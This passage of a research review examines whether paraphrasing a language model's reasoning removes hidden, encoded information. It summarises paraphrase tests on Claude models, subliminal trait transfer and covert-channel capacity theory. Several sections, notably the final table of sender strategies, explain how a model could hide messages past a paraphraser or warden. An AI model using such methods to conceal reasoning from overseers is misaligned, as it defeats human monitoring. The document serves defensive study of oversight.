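Paraphrasing can make a text less useful even when it contains no hidden information. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the scores of answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 by 8%. On the mathematics questions, Roger and Greenblatt found that the loss was very small compared with the quality gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They expect little loss where a text's value lies in its ideas, as in planning or medicine, and more where exact wording matters, as in poetry.

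Because they judged only the appearance of the mathematical reasoning, their result doesn't show whether a model could still use the paraphrased steps to reach the right answer. In one of their samples, the paraphraser corrected a multiplication and so changed the final answer from 1/20 to 1/208. (Both answers were wrong.)

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested what happens when a model has to continue from a paraphrase of its own reasoning. They used nine open models and problems in mathematics, science and logic that all nine had solved. They interrupted each trace at one of five points, from about 10% to 90% of the way through, and had another model paraphrase everything up to there. The original model then continued from the new version, eight times for each paraphrase.

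Paraphrasing made the models less accurate and their traces shorter, though they usually still reached the right answer. Von Recum and colleagues connect this to the loss of expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", which help a model notice and correct its mistakes. In one example, the original trace began "Okay, so I need to solve this problem" and included "Hmm", while the paraphrase began with a tidy statement of the task.

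Any reader can recognize the model's expressions of doubt, so they aren't a hidden code. But a paraphraser told to keep the content may treat them as style and remove them. So if a model does worse with paraphrased reasoning, that alone doesn't show that it was hiding anything. The same problem affects tests that train a model on paraphrased reasoning.

Paraphrasing also takes time and money. At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase each of GPT-4's answers once added 5% to the cost and about 50% to the waiting time. Sheffield and colleagues explain that rewriting a trace while the model is still working on it takes more computation, because the model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed and has to recalculate them when that text changes.

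A developer could save money by paraphrasing less often, but this weakens the protection. Between two rewrites, a model might carry out a long series of hidden steps and then state the result in plain words. The paraphraser would remove the steps and keep the result. Sheffield and colleagues suggest reserving frequent paraphrasing for important security applications, or using it for spot checks that compare a model's behaviour with and without it. A spot check could reveal hidden reasoning that a model relies on regularly, but could easily miss reasoning it hides only on rare, important occasions.

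## Tests of what trained models carry through paraphrases

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted the hidden information by prompting a model, teaching it a code or running a watermarking program. Developers also want to know whether a model hides information in its reasoning without being asked to. Researchers then have no known message to decode, so they can't count the bits that survive paraphrasing. Instead, they paraphrase the model's reasoning and measure whether it becomes less useful.

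Lanham and colleagues introduced this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They had one model paraphrase the beginning of another model's trace, let the original model continue from there, and checked its answer. On most tasks the paraphrase barely changed accuracy, so the exact wording apparently wasn't carrying hidden steps. But developers had not yet begun to train models at length to reason by trial and error, and such training could reward encoded reasoning.

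### Training a model on paraphrased reasoning

In March 2025, Anthropic reported a test on an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had learned to reason by trial and error. The researchers took 10,000 of its reasoning traces that led to correct answers on maths problems and had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them. They then trained two copies of the base model, the version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from before its reasoning training. One copy learned to write traces like the originals, and the other learned to write traces like the paraphrases. If the original wording carried useful hidden steps, the copy trained on paraphrases should solve fewer problems.

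The two copies were almost equally accurate on MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The researchers concluded that encoded reasoning played no significant role in how the model solved them.

The researchers had tried to remove structure as well as wording. A model might, for example, store a bit by choosing between a bulleted and a numbered list, and use the bit later in the trace. So they instructed the paraphraser to follow standard formatting rules, and sampled its words with some randomness. In the published examples, the paraphraser rewrote several different expressions of doubt as "This is wrong."

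The researchers also varied the test:

- They cut the traces into chunks and paraphrased each chunk separately. Accuracy was slightly lower than with whole-trace paraphrases. But the chunked versions had a less consistent style, and the researchers had not discarded the ones whose length had changed by more than 25%, as they did in the main test, so the extra loss may have nothing to do with hidden information.
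- They trained four weaker base models on the same traces. All were much less accurate, but it again made little difference whether they learned from originals or paraphrases.
- They deleted words at random and trained one of the weaker models on what was left. Deleting 5% of the words reduced accuracy slightly and deleting 20% reduced it a lot, with no significant difference between originals and paraphrases. The researchers considered this ambiguous, since a model may simply struggle to learn from damaged text.
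- They trained models to answer with an empty trace, or after counting from 1 to 3,000. Both did poorly, so the benefit of reasoning came from what the traces contained and not just from the extra computation that a longer text allows.

Anwar and colleagues argue that both a gap and the absence of one are hard to interpret in this kind of test. A gap could be missing because the paraphraser failed to remove the code, or because the base model never learned the code from the original traces, which would leave both copies without it. A gap could also appear without any code if the paraphraser dropped legitimate steps or wrote in a style that was harder to learn. In von Recum and colleagues' experiments, paraphrases lost useful expressions of doubt, which suggests that this is a real possibility.

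The choice of problems also limits the result, because mathematics leaves less room for a code than open-ended tasks do. The traces came from runs with a generous length limit, so the model was under little pressure to compress its reasoning into something unreadable. Like the steganographic gap, the test can detect only hidden information that helps with the test task.

### If the paraphraser only translates the code

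A more specific objection is that a paraphraser may be too consistent to remove a code. Suppose the original model writes a numbered list whenever an equation will follow, and the paraphraser turns every numbered list into a bulleted one. The bulleted list still predicts the equation, so a model trained on the paraphrases can learn the translated code and use it just as well. In the same way, a censor who swaps "dead" and "deceased" every time leaves the whole bit in place.

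The researchers replied that their paraphraser did more than translate. If it always writes a bulleted list, or picks the type of list at random, the list is no longer linked to the equation. They had seen a good deal of both standardisation and random variation in the paraphrases, but agreed that nobody knew how much of the original structure was left.

They also roughly estimated the most that such a code could help. They would have been very surprised if paraphrasing had broken less than a fifth of any such links. If it broke at least a fifth, and the code's benefit shrank in proportion, then the full benefit was at most five times the measured gap in accuracy. They put this limit at about 7 percentage points, which implies a gap of about 1.4 points. Reasoning as a whole raised accuracy by more than 50 points, so even in this worst case most of the benefit would have come from steps that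 anyone could read. By the same argument, a gap of 5 points on a newer model would be alarming, because encoded reasoning could then account for half of the benefit.

The bound is uncertain, partly because the measured gap is so small. The researchers measured accuracy on samples of 1,500. If each copy got about 75% right, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. The true gap could then easily be zero, but it could also be 3 points, which would raise the bound to 15.

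The assumption of proportional loss is a bigger problem. Suppose a model stores each hidden bit in three places, and paraphrasing erases a fifth of these places at random. Fewer than 1% of the bits lose all three copies, so the model keeps almost all of the code's benefit, and multiplying the gap by five would greatly underestimate that benefit. Training that never paraphrases a model's reasoning does not particularly encourage such redundancy, but ordinary text contains plenty of it. The researchers also warned of a related problem, that a small part of the visible reasoning might provide most of the gain in accuracy.

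The paraphraser, a model from the same family, might also have recognised a code and preserved it, though the researchers thought this very unlikely. They also tried to use a smaller Claude model, but gave up because it was very hard to get it to paraphrase long texts.

### Paraphrasing while the model reasons

A more direct test would paraphrase the trace while the model is still writing it, as a defender would. But accuracy could drop for reasons other than the loss of hidden information. The model may do worse because its earlier thoughts now appear in an unfamiliar style. In exploratory work for the 2025 test, the model's accuracy on MATH fell by 7% when the researchers asked it to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, even though they paraphrased nothing.

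A developer could remove this distraction by training the model with the paraphraser in place. But that training could also turn the model into an adaptive sender. If accuracy recovered, the developer couldn't tell whether the model had learned to cope with the new style or to get information past the paraphraser.

### A later test on Claude Opus 4.6

Anwar and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only leading developer to have publicly reported tests for encoded reasoning. Anthropic's 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 describes another test based on training with paraphrased reasoning. Replacing the model's thinking text with a paraphrase did not reduce its ability to solve maths problems. Anthropic expects the result to hold more widely because, among the subjects on which it trained the model heavily, maths is one of those that should benefit most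 from encoded reasoning.

The report also argues that Claude Opus 4.6 had little incentive to hide its reasoning, since Anthropic did not directly train it to make its reasoning look any particular way. It notes that an incentive could have arisen indirectly, because early in training the model learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, and some of those had been under pressure to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

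In a change from the 2025 findings, Claude Opus 4.6 benefits somewhat when filler, such as a repeated "1 2 3", replaces its reasoning. The filler contains no information about the problem, so the model must be using the extra processing steps for computation that never appears in the text. Paraphrasing can't detect or prevent this. Anthropic considers it a much smaller risk than encoded reasoning because such computation has to run almost entirely in parallel, so the model can't write down one hidden result and build on it in the next step.

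The tests make it unlikely that either model depended on hidden wording to solve maths problems. But they measured accuracy on those problems, not the number of hidden bits. A few bits per kilobyte, such as the 3 that Roger and Greenblatt's planted messages reached, could still be present in the traces and survive paraphrasing.

### Traits in unrelated text

Other research has found that models put information into text without being asked to. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a student model on text written by a teacher model. In their best-known example, they told the teacher to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. After training on the numbers, the student was 48 percentage points more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Misaligned behaviour, which conflicts with what developers intend, could pass from teacher to student in the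 same way.

Here the teacher is the sender, although it has no message to send, and the training process is the receiver. Nobody seems able to read the signal in the text directly, and only a model that trains on the text picks it up. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that Cloud and colleagues asked language models to judge the data and also gave them the data as examples in a prompt, but neither method identified the trait.

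Numbers have no meaning to preserve, so these experiments don't directly concern paraphrasing. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested ordinary sentences instead. The teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, was instructed to love a certain animal. Its only task was to paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, 15 or 16 times each.

A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers discarded those that scored 0.95 or less out of 1. They also removed any that contained words related to the animal. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, and a control copy on paraphrases by a teacher without the instructions. They asked both copies 50 questions about favourite animals, 200 times each.

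A repeat of the experiment used sentences that insulted the teacher's favorite animal. A teacher that loved dolphins, for instance, had to paraphrase a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. The table gives the difference between the two students, in percentage points.

| Animal the paraphraser loved | Unrelated sentences | Insulting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
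| Owl | +3.6 (could be chance) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

A student trained on thousands of faithful paraphrases of insults to dolphins developed a stronger preference for dolphins. Control students trained on equally insulting paraphrases showed no significant change from the original model, so the frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain the effect.

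The obvious alternative explanation is that the paraphrases weren't quite faithful. Gisler and colleagues had another model check the filtered texts, and it rejected about 2% or fewer. Among the insulting sentences, they found softened or reversed insults in at most 0.3% of cases. They also looked for suspicious vocabulary and found the word "wave" five times in the dolphin-loving model's paraphrases and once in the control's. Each use fitted its context, and four extra words in 10,000 sentences could hardly have such an effect. But they can't exclude subtler differences in meaning, and no human raters checked the paraphrases.

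### A paraphraser can add information

This experiment is unsettling for a defender because the paraphraser itself added the signal, a liking for dolphins that was not in the original sentences.

This doesn't contradict the theorem that an ideal paraphraser passes on no more than the entropy of meaning. That theorem limits what gets through from the sender. Write T for some trait of the paraphraser, F for the meaning of the text and R for the paraphrase. Once the meaning is fixed, the paraphrase can still carry

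I(T; R | F) ≤ H(R | F)

bits about the paraphraser, where H(R | F) is the entropy of its wording. At the hotel, a colleague who ignores the clerk's phrasing and chooses among four of his own removes the clerk's 2 bits of wording from each tip, but he can put in 2 bits of his own. A paraphraser that gave every meaning one standard wording would have no such room.

The experiment measured very little information. Identifying whether the paraphraser was told to love dolphins, told to love eagles or given no instructions takes at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. If the sentences averaged 80 characters, the student trained on about 800 KB of text, which makes the rate about 0.002 bits per KB. That is over a thousand times less than the highest rates experimenters have achieved through a paraphraser. The text may contain much more information, since the experiment looked for only one trait at a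 time. But the student had already learned what dolphins are and what it means to like them, so the text only had to make it more likely to express that preference. A low rate in bits per KB is therefore less reassuring when a developer trains a model on a large collection of paraphrases than when a model reads one paraphrase.

Sheffield and colleagues warned that a copy of the suspect model might cooperate with the sender if used as the paraphraser. Gisler and colleagues' result suggests that a copy could also pass on its traits unintentionally. But they tested only five animal preferences in one small model, and only two transferred strongly.

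### How unrelated text can carry a trait

The most detailed explanation so far comes from Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. While a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list that one adds to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. Blank and colleagues computed two of them:

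v_teacher = average of (activations with the cat-loving instructions − activations with neutral ones),

v_student = average of (activations of the trained student − activations of the original model).

The two vectors pointed in similar directions and grew more alike during training. Adding v_student to the original model made it favour the animal without any training. Undoing the student's change along that direction removed over half the effect. Blank and colleagues also removed v_teacher from the teacher while it wrote, and students trained on the resulting text hardly acquired the trait. The results were similar with code and paraphrased text.

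On this account, the vector that makes a model love cats also has side effects on its choice of unrelated numbers or words. The student trains on text that shows only these side effects. The easiest way for it to reproduce them is to learn the vector, which also makes it love cats. Each model represents concepts in its own way, so the side effects differ between models. This would explain why the trait usually fails to pass to a student built on a different model.

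The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Among 16 animals, students tended to pick up preferences for those that a steering vector could make a model prefer. Steering had no effect for four animals, and preferences for those animals did not transfer.

Steering vectors are probably not the whole explanation. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students can also acquire skills from unrelated data. On a letter-counting test, the best steering vector raised a model's accuracy from 27.3% to 48.8%, but the most successful student reached 59.8%.

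Hadley and Gultepe found evidence that the signal consists of meaningless side effects. They added random noise to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and used the same noisy model as both teacher and student. The transfer of preferences became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in another. Noise should have weakened the transfer if the signal depended on meaningful associations, such as the one between cats and nine lives.

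But Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues on a central point. When they made a teacher prefer an animal by adding a steering vector, its students learned that vector. When they used written instructions instead, as most studies do, the students acquired the preference without learning a similar vector. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe built theirs by asking the model to describe each animal, whereas Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the instructions, and a request to describe cats may not affect a model in the same way as an instruction to love them. The choice of vector can't explain the whole disagreement, because Hadley and Gultepe also failed to fit a new steering vector directly to the data from an instructed teacher.

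### How much depends on the training method

Subliminal learning is also less robust than the first results suggested. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, link it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap and popular way to train a model further. LoRA leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a correction to them,

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA,

where B and A are two narrow matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r determines how complex it can be.

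Nief and colleagues found that the effect rises with LoRA rank and then falls. With a teacher that favored wolves, a Qwen student named the wolf in 1% of its answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before training. The rank that produced the strongest effect varied by animal. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found no effect from training all the weights in any of three models.

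The questions also had to come with the same opening instructions as the training data. The rank-32 student that preferred wolves had trained with Qwen's standard instructions, which tell the model its name. Without them, it named the wolf in only 13% of its answers. Nief and colleagues traced much of the effect to the model's processing of the word "Qwen", which appeared in every training example.

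The choice of training algorithm may matter too. Blank and colleagues got the effect only with algorithms that adjust the step size separately for each weight. They mention that other researchers got it without this adjustment after tuning the settings, but they couldn't reproduce that result themselves.

Calling the effect an artifact of LoRA may still be too strong. Cloud and colleagues found it in small image-recognition networks after a single step of the plain algorithm. Gisler and colleagues trained their students through OpenAI's commercial service, which doesn't disclose its method, so outsiders can't tell whether their result depends on LoRA. Even an effect limited to LoRA would matter in practice, because LoRA is so common.

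The signal doesn't need to travel in the teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student wrote strings of numbers or invented syllables, and a judge with a hidden preference for one animal scored them. The student trained only on its own strings and those scores, yet its preference moved towards the judge's animal. Paraphrasing the judge's writing would not have helped, because the student saw none of it. The experimenters detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model.

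### Whether rewriting by another model removes the trait

A defender training on a biased teacher's text would want an unbiased model to paraphrase it first. The studies that mention paraphrasing as a remedy mostly did not test this. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found subliminal learning to be fragile. According to Gisler and colleagues, Schrodi's team paraphrased the student's task prompt so that it no longer matched the teacher's, and this reduced the transfer. The result fits Nief and colleagues' finding that the setting matters. Hadley and Gultepe cite the study as showing that paraphrasing destroys the signal, but it doesn't show what happens when someone rewrites the teacher's own words.

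*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to reasoning traces. The researchers instructed teacher models to love an animal, had them write out solutions to school maths problems, and removed wrong answers and any mention of the animal. Student models trained on these traces became more likely to name the animal, by 3.3 percentage points on average across five models and by 13.3 points in the most susceptible one. The increase was averaged over the course of training because the preference often rose and then fell.

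Yanagisawa and colleagues then paraphrased the instructions that accompanied each problem, such as where to put the final answer, and students still acquired the trait in many cases. But the paraphrasing left the teacher's reasoning unchanged, so its wording could still carry the signal.

They had more success changing the training itself. They penalised the student for moving away from the original model's predictions, strongly at first and then less and less. This cut the average increase from 3.3 to 0.85 points and reduced the gain in maths accuracy by less than one point. The method doesn't require rewriting the text or knowing which trait it carries.

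A rewrite by an unrelated model would probably weaken the signal. Hadley and Gultepe report that even shuffling the numbers in a teacher's sequences destroys it. They also describe Schrodi and colleagues' finding that most of the signal comes from a small share of the tokens, where the teacher's instructions change which token it would choose. A paraphraser that picked its own words would replace many of those tokens. Any signal it added would come from a different model, so the student would be less likely to pick up a trait from it. But the watermark tests suggest that one ordinary rewrite can leave half of a signal in the wording, and a student that trains on thousands of texts could still learn from what remains.

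## An estimate for a long reasoning trace

The experiments described so far mostly used short texts, but a model working on a hard problem can write a reasoning trace as long as a novel. A trace of 100,000 tokens, at about four characters per token, is about 400 KB, or some 68,000 words. The totals below illustrate how much hidden information might survive paraphrasing in a trace of that length. They aren't measurements, and they depend heavily on the assumptions.

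### Two ways to reach about a thousand bits

The simplest estimate takes the 3 bits per KB that Roger and Greenblatt reported and multiplies it by the length:

3 bits per KB × 400 KB = 1,200 bits = 150 bytes.

This estimate applies a rate measured on answers of about 1 KB to a text several hundred times as long. The true rate could be higher because error-correcting codes work better on long messages, or lower if the task determines most of what the trace contains.

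Either way, 1,200 bits would be a very small share of the text's entropy. The answers Llama 2 wrote for Roger and Greenblatt had a little over 0.6 bits of entropy per character, and at that rate the whole trace would have about 250,000 bits.

The second estimate excludes wording and counts only free choices of content, which even an ideal paraphraser has to preserve. Suppose the trace has 1,000 steps of 100 tokens each. If every step gives the model one free choice between two equally good options, such as which of two examples to use, the trace can carry 1,000 bits. If only one step in 20 gives it such a choice, the trace can carry 50 bits.

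Adding the two estimates would count some content twice. Roger and Greenblatt's figure already includes content, since some of the messages that survived in their tests were made-up acronyms and names.

### Which assumption matters most

The content estimate is a product of a few factors, and it is easy to change them one at a time:

| Assumption | Bits in the trace |
|---|---|
| Every step has one free choice between two options | 1,000 |
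| Each choice has four options | 2,000 |
| The paraphraser reverses one choice in ten | 531 |
| Steps are twice as long, so there are 500 | 500 |
| The sender must imitate a habit of picking the same option nine times in ten | 469 |
| Only one step in 20 has a free choice | 50 |

The total depends most on how often the task leaves a free choice. The number of options per choice matters much less, because the bits grow only with its logarithm. If only one step in 20 leaves a free choice, each choice would need about a million options to bring the total back to 1,000 bits. Some choices do have that many options. For example, a single 20-digit number that the sender can pick freely adds 66 bits, more than the other 50 choices together.

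The first estimate also depends on this, though less obviously. Bai and colleagues' messages survived at roughly 16 bits per KB in everyday conversation, which leaves many free choices. At that rate, 400 KB would carry about 6,400 bits.

None of the experiments counted the free choices in a real reasoning trace. A defender could roughly estimate the number by collecting several sound solutions to the same problem and noting where their content differs. A small collection would miss rare but acceptable options, so the estimate would tend to be too low.

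### A signal, a key and a plan

Whether 1,200 bits is a lot depends on the message. The table compares three kinds, assuming a code that uses the available capacity fully.

| Message | Bits | Text needed at 3 bits per KB | Steps needed if one in 20 has a free two-way choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 0.3 KB | 20 |
| 128-bit encryption key | 128 | 43 KB | 2,560 |
| 300-word plan, compressed | about 1,100 | about 360 KB | about 22,000 |
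| The same plan, one byte per character | about 14,000 | about 4,700 KB | about 280,000 |

A yes-or-no signal is very hard to stop in a text this long. In the watermark tests, after the most effective attack, the detector still flagged 3% of marked 200-token texts, compared with 1% of unmarked ones. The trace contains 500 passages of that length. If the sender marks all of them for "yes" and none for "no", the receiver can expect about 15 flagged passages for "yes" and 5 for "no". A receiver who reads ten or more flags as "yes" would be right about 95% of the time, provided the passages are independent. One bit can also be all the receiver needs, as in Anwar and colleagues' loan experiment, where a single hidden bit settled each decision.

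At 3 bits per KB, the 128-bit key fits into about a tenth of the trace. Fifty free choices are too few to encode the whole key, but encoding 50 of its bits would still help someone guess it, by reducing the number of possible keys from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁷⁸.

The plan fits in the trace, nearly filling it, only if sender and receiver compress it with a language model that predicts most of each sentence. The figure of 1,100 bits is based on the entropy of Llama 2's answers, and an unusual plan would be less predictable, so it would need more bits. A program can do this compression, but a model hiding information in its own reasoning would have to do it without a program. Without compression, the 300-word plan would need about 12 traces.

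These sizes also assume that the receiver knows nothing about the plan beforehand. If both sides already have a list of 1,000 possible plans, identifying one takes only 10 bits. Intermediate results in a calculation can be just as short. Roger and Greenblatt's model hid one in its choice among 18 opening sentences, which can carry about 4.2 bits. A trace that carried 1,200 bits could hold nearly 290 results of that size.

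For secrets too large for one trace, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a paper on stopping secrets from leaking through a model's outputs, gives a lower bound on the number of messages. If each message has capacity C and the receiver may decode the secret wrongly with probability at most ε, then sending b bits takes at least about

n ≥ [(1 − ε)b − 1] / C

messages. With 50 bits per trace and a 1% chance of error, the key needs three traces. A file of one terabyte, which is the scale of a large model's weights, would need more than 6 billion traces even at 1,200 bits each. A defender who mainly wants to protect such a file can therefore accept a rate that would be far too high for protecting a password.

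### Bandwidth thresholds

Computer security had to decide decades ago how much leakage was acceptable. The US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book from the colour of the cover, included *A Guideline on Covert Channels* with three thresholds:

- More than 100 bits per second is high. Many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as people normally read data from it.
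- Less than 1 bit per second is acceptable in most settings.
- Where possible, the system should be able to keep a record of the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

The guideline accepted some leakage because closing slow channels often made the computer slower for its legitimate users.

If a model writes 100 tokens per second, 3 bits per KB comes to 1.2 bits per second, just over the guideline's limit for an acceptable channel. A hundred copies running at once would leak 120 bits per second in total, which is high by the same guideline. But bits per second is a poor measure for reasoning traces, because a model that writes at half the speed halves the rate while its finished trace carries just as many hidden bits. A defender needs to know how many of those bits a receiver can collect before acting on them.

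### The short-message problem

Even a capacity of zero doesn't make a channel safe. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a noiseless channel that gets slower every time someone uses it. The first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, the third four and the fourth eight. After n bits, 2ⁿ − 1 ticks have passed, so the average rate is

n / (2ⁿ − 1),

which approaches zero as n grows. Since capacity is a long-run rate, the capacity is zero. Yet four bits get through perfectly in the first 15 ticks. Their second example is a channel that transmits 100 bits in its first tick and only noise from then on. It also has zero capacity, and it leaks most of an encryption key at once.

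Moskowitz and Kang propose that designers supplement capacity with a "small message criterion", which states the length of message that may get through, in how much time and with what fidelity. They leave the limits to the designer, who can tighten them for more sensitive data. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from systems that only a sufficiently high continuous rate would endanger. A system guarding a key belongs to the first kind, and a system guarding a terabyte of weights to the second.

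Maximal leakage limits how much a paraphrase can improve a receiver's guess, so a defender can use it to convert a criterion of this sort into a limit in bits. Suppose the defender wants the chance of someone guessing a random 128-bit key to stay below one in a billion, or about 2⁻³⁰. A leakage of ℓ bits can multiply the original chance of 2⁻¹²⁸ by at most 2^ℓ, so the whole trace may leak up to about 98 bits. Now suppose the secret is a random yes or no, which a receiver can guess 50% of the time without the trace, and the defender wants to keep that chance to at most 51%. The trace may then leak only log₂ 1.02, or about 0.03 bits, which is more than 3,000 times less than for the key.

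### The square-root law

The estimates so far assume that hidden information grows in proportion to the length of the text. It may grow more slowly if someone is also looking for signs of a hidden message. In his 2010 lecture *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, the computer scientist Andrew Ker explains the square-root law of steganography: a sender who can't imitate innocent material exactly can safely hide only an amount proportional to the square root of the material's length.

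Ker's simplest version has a text made of n independent yes-or-no choices. In innocent text, each choice is a yes with probability p. The sender uses m of the n places for the message, and there a yes has a slightly different probability q, because the sender's idea of normal text is a little off. A warden who knows p counts the yeses. The message shifts the expected count by m(q − p), while chance alone makes the count vary with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). The warden's evidence is the ratio of the two:

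z = m(q − p) / √(np(1 − p)).

If m grows faster than √n, z grows without limit, and the warden can detect the message with as few errors as desired. If m grows more slowly than √n, z shrinks towards zero. Ker proves that no other test helps the warden in this case either, because the statistical difference between the two kinds of text depends on m²/n, which also shrinks towards zero.

For example, suppose p = 0.5, q = 0.6, and the sender wants to keep z at 1, where the warden can hardly distinguish the message from chance. In a text with 1,000 choices, the sender can use 158 of them. A text 100 times as long has 100,000 choices, but the sender can use only 1,581 of them, so it holds only about ten times as much hidden information.

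Applied to the trace, the law would make a large difference. If 3 bits were the most that a sender could safely hide in 1 KB, then 400 KB would allow 3 × √400 = 60 bits, not 1,200. (This is only an illustration of the scaling. Roger and Greenblatt's 3 bits per KB is a limit set mainly by a paraphraser, not by a warden who counts words.)

*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) tested the law on digital images, using three ways of hiding data and four ways of detecting it, and the results followed a square root closely. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) proved the law for material in which each symbol depends on the one before. That proof doesn't directly cover text, because words can depend on others much further back. Ker conjectures that the law holds more widely, as long as the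 influence of one part on another falls quickly enough with distance.

A square-root law also holds for an active warden if the sender and receiver have no secret key. *A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) showed that the number of changes needed to derail such a message grows no faster than the square root of the text's length. A longer text is therefore less robust, because changing a smaller share of it is enough. For example, if a receiver takes the majority of 10,000 choices that look like fair coin tosses, the winning side typically leads by about 80, so reversing about 40 choices, or 0.4% of the text, changes the result. With a million choices, reversing about 0.04% would be enough.

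This second law doesn't apply if the two sides shared a key in advance. Two unrelated models that had never communicated would first have to agree on a key, and Li and Craver conclude that an active warden can postpone that first exchange indefinitely. Copies of the same model might not need the exchange, since they share all their training.

### Why a language model may escape the law

The square-root law assumes that the sender doesn't know exactly how innocent material is distributed. In a second paper from 2010, *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information*, Ker explains that a sender with this knowledge can imitate innocent material perfectly, so the amount of hidden information grows in proportion to length. The square-root law applies if only the warden has this knowledge, and a parallel law holds if the warden's knowledge is also imperfect.

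Nobody can describe exactly what photographs a camera would have produced. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a survey of the field, concludes that all practical methods for such media are therefore imperfect. A language model, by contrast, calculates the probability of every possible next token. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) notes that this gives a sender the precise distribution needed for perfect imitation. Many commercial models don't show these probabilities to users, but the program that runs the model still has access to them.

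A sender can sometimes imitate a model's normal choices perfectly. Suppose the model normally picks each of two examples half the time, and the sender uses the choice to carry one bit of an encrypted message. Encrypted bits look like coin tosses, so each example still appears half the time, and counting them can't show that a message is there. The sender can do this in every trace, so 100 traces carry 100 times as much hidden information as one.

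The sender doesn't always need to know the exact distribution of innocent text. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) studies a sender who can only draw samples of innocent text, and assumes that each part of the text depends on a limited stretch before it. Wang and Moulin describe a cruder method, in which the sender goes through innocent texts until one happens to encode the right message. This works for any distribution, but every extra bit doubles the number of texts to search, so a 20-bit message takes about a million texts.

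Even with a paraphraser rewriting the text, the amount of hidden information can grow in proportion to the text's length rather than its square root. Wang and Moulin prove that a sender with a secret key can get information past an active warden at a steady rate while remaining perfectly undetectable. When the innocent text is a series of evenly balanced yes-or-no statements, the need to stay undetectable doesn't reduce the sender's capacity. In other cases it can lower the rate, but the rate still doesn't shrink as the text grows.

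However, a model that calculates its probabilities can't necessarily exploit them. In normal use, a separate program makes the random choice among tokens, and the model doesn't control it. To send a message by itself, the model would have to shift its own probabilities depending on the message, with the shifts averaging out over all messages. Doing this exactly, thousands of times, while also solving a problem, is much harder than running a steganography program. If the model did it only approximately and the warden had a good record of its innocent behaviour, the square-root law would apply again.

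The warden may not have a sample of traces without hidden messages, since collecting one requires already knowing which traces have none. The best available substitute could be traces from an earlier version of the model, before the training that might have taught it a code. But the same training also changes the model's style for ordinary reasons, so a difference between the two versions would be weak evidence of a code.

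### What a sender can exploit, and what the defences cost

A sender has several general ways of getting information past a paraphraser. Each has a limit, and each has at least one defence.

| What the sender relies on | Why it works in theory | What limits it | Defence, with its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Error correction makes any rate below capacity reliable | Repetition takes up text, so less information fits | Shorter summaries, which lose useful detail |
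| Content instead of wording | A faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning | log₂ N bits for N acceptable options, and nothing where the task dictates the content | Standard content, which rules out better but unusual choices |
| Items that must be kept exactly | Changing a name, number or line of code could break the text | Only freely chosen items can carry a message, and odd ones attract attention | Standard values from a known source, which many tasks don't have |
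| Predictable rewriting | A receiver can work backwards from the paraphraser's substitutions | The substitutions must keep different originals distinct, and the code must fit them | Randomised rewriting or a different rewriting model, which add errors and expense |
| Spreading over many texts | Small amounts of information add up | The receiver needs access to all the texts, and an overseer can pool them too | Shorter summaries between tasks, which leave later steps with less context |

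Some of these defences disrupt honest use much less than others, and two examples from Moskowitz and Kang help to explain why. In the first, an update to a shared database goes through only if all 15 users approve it. A spy among them can signal to an accomplice by approving or rejecting updates. The system can mask the signal by making each user reject updates at random. In their model, a 10% chance of rejection per user cuts the channel's capacity from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, but an honest update then takes nearly five attempts on average. At 20%, capacity falls to 0.03 bits and an update takes about 28 attempts.

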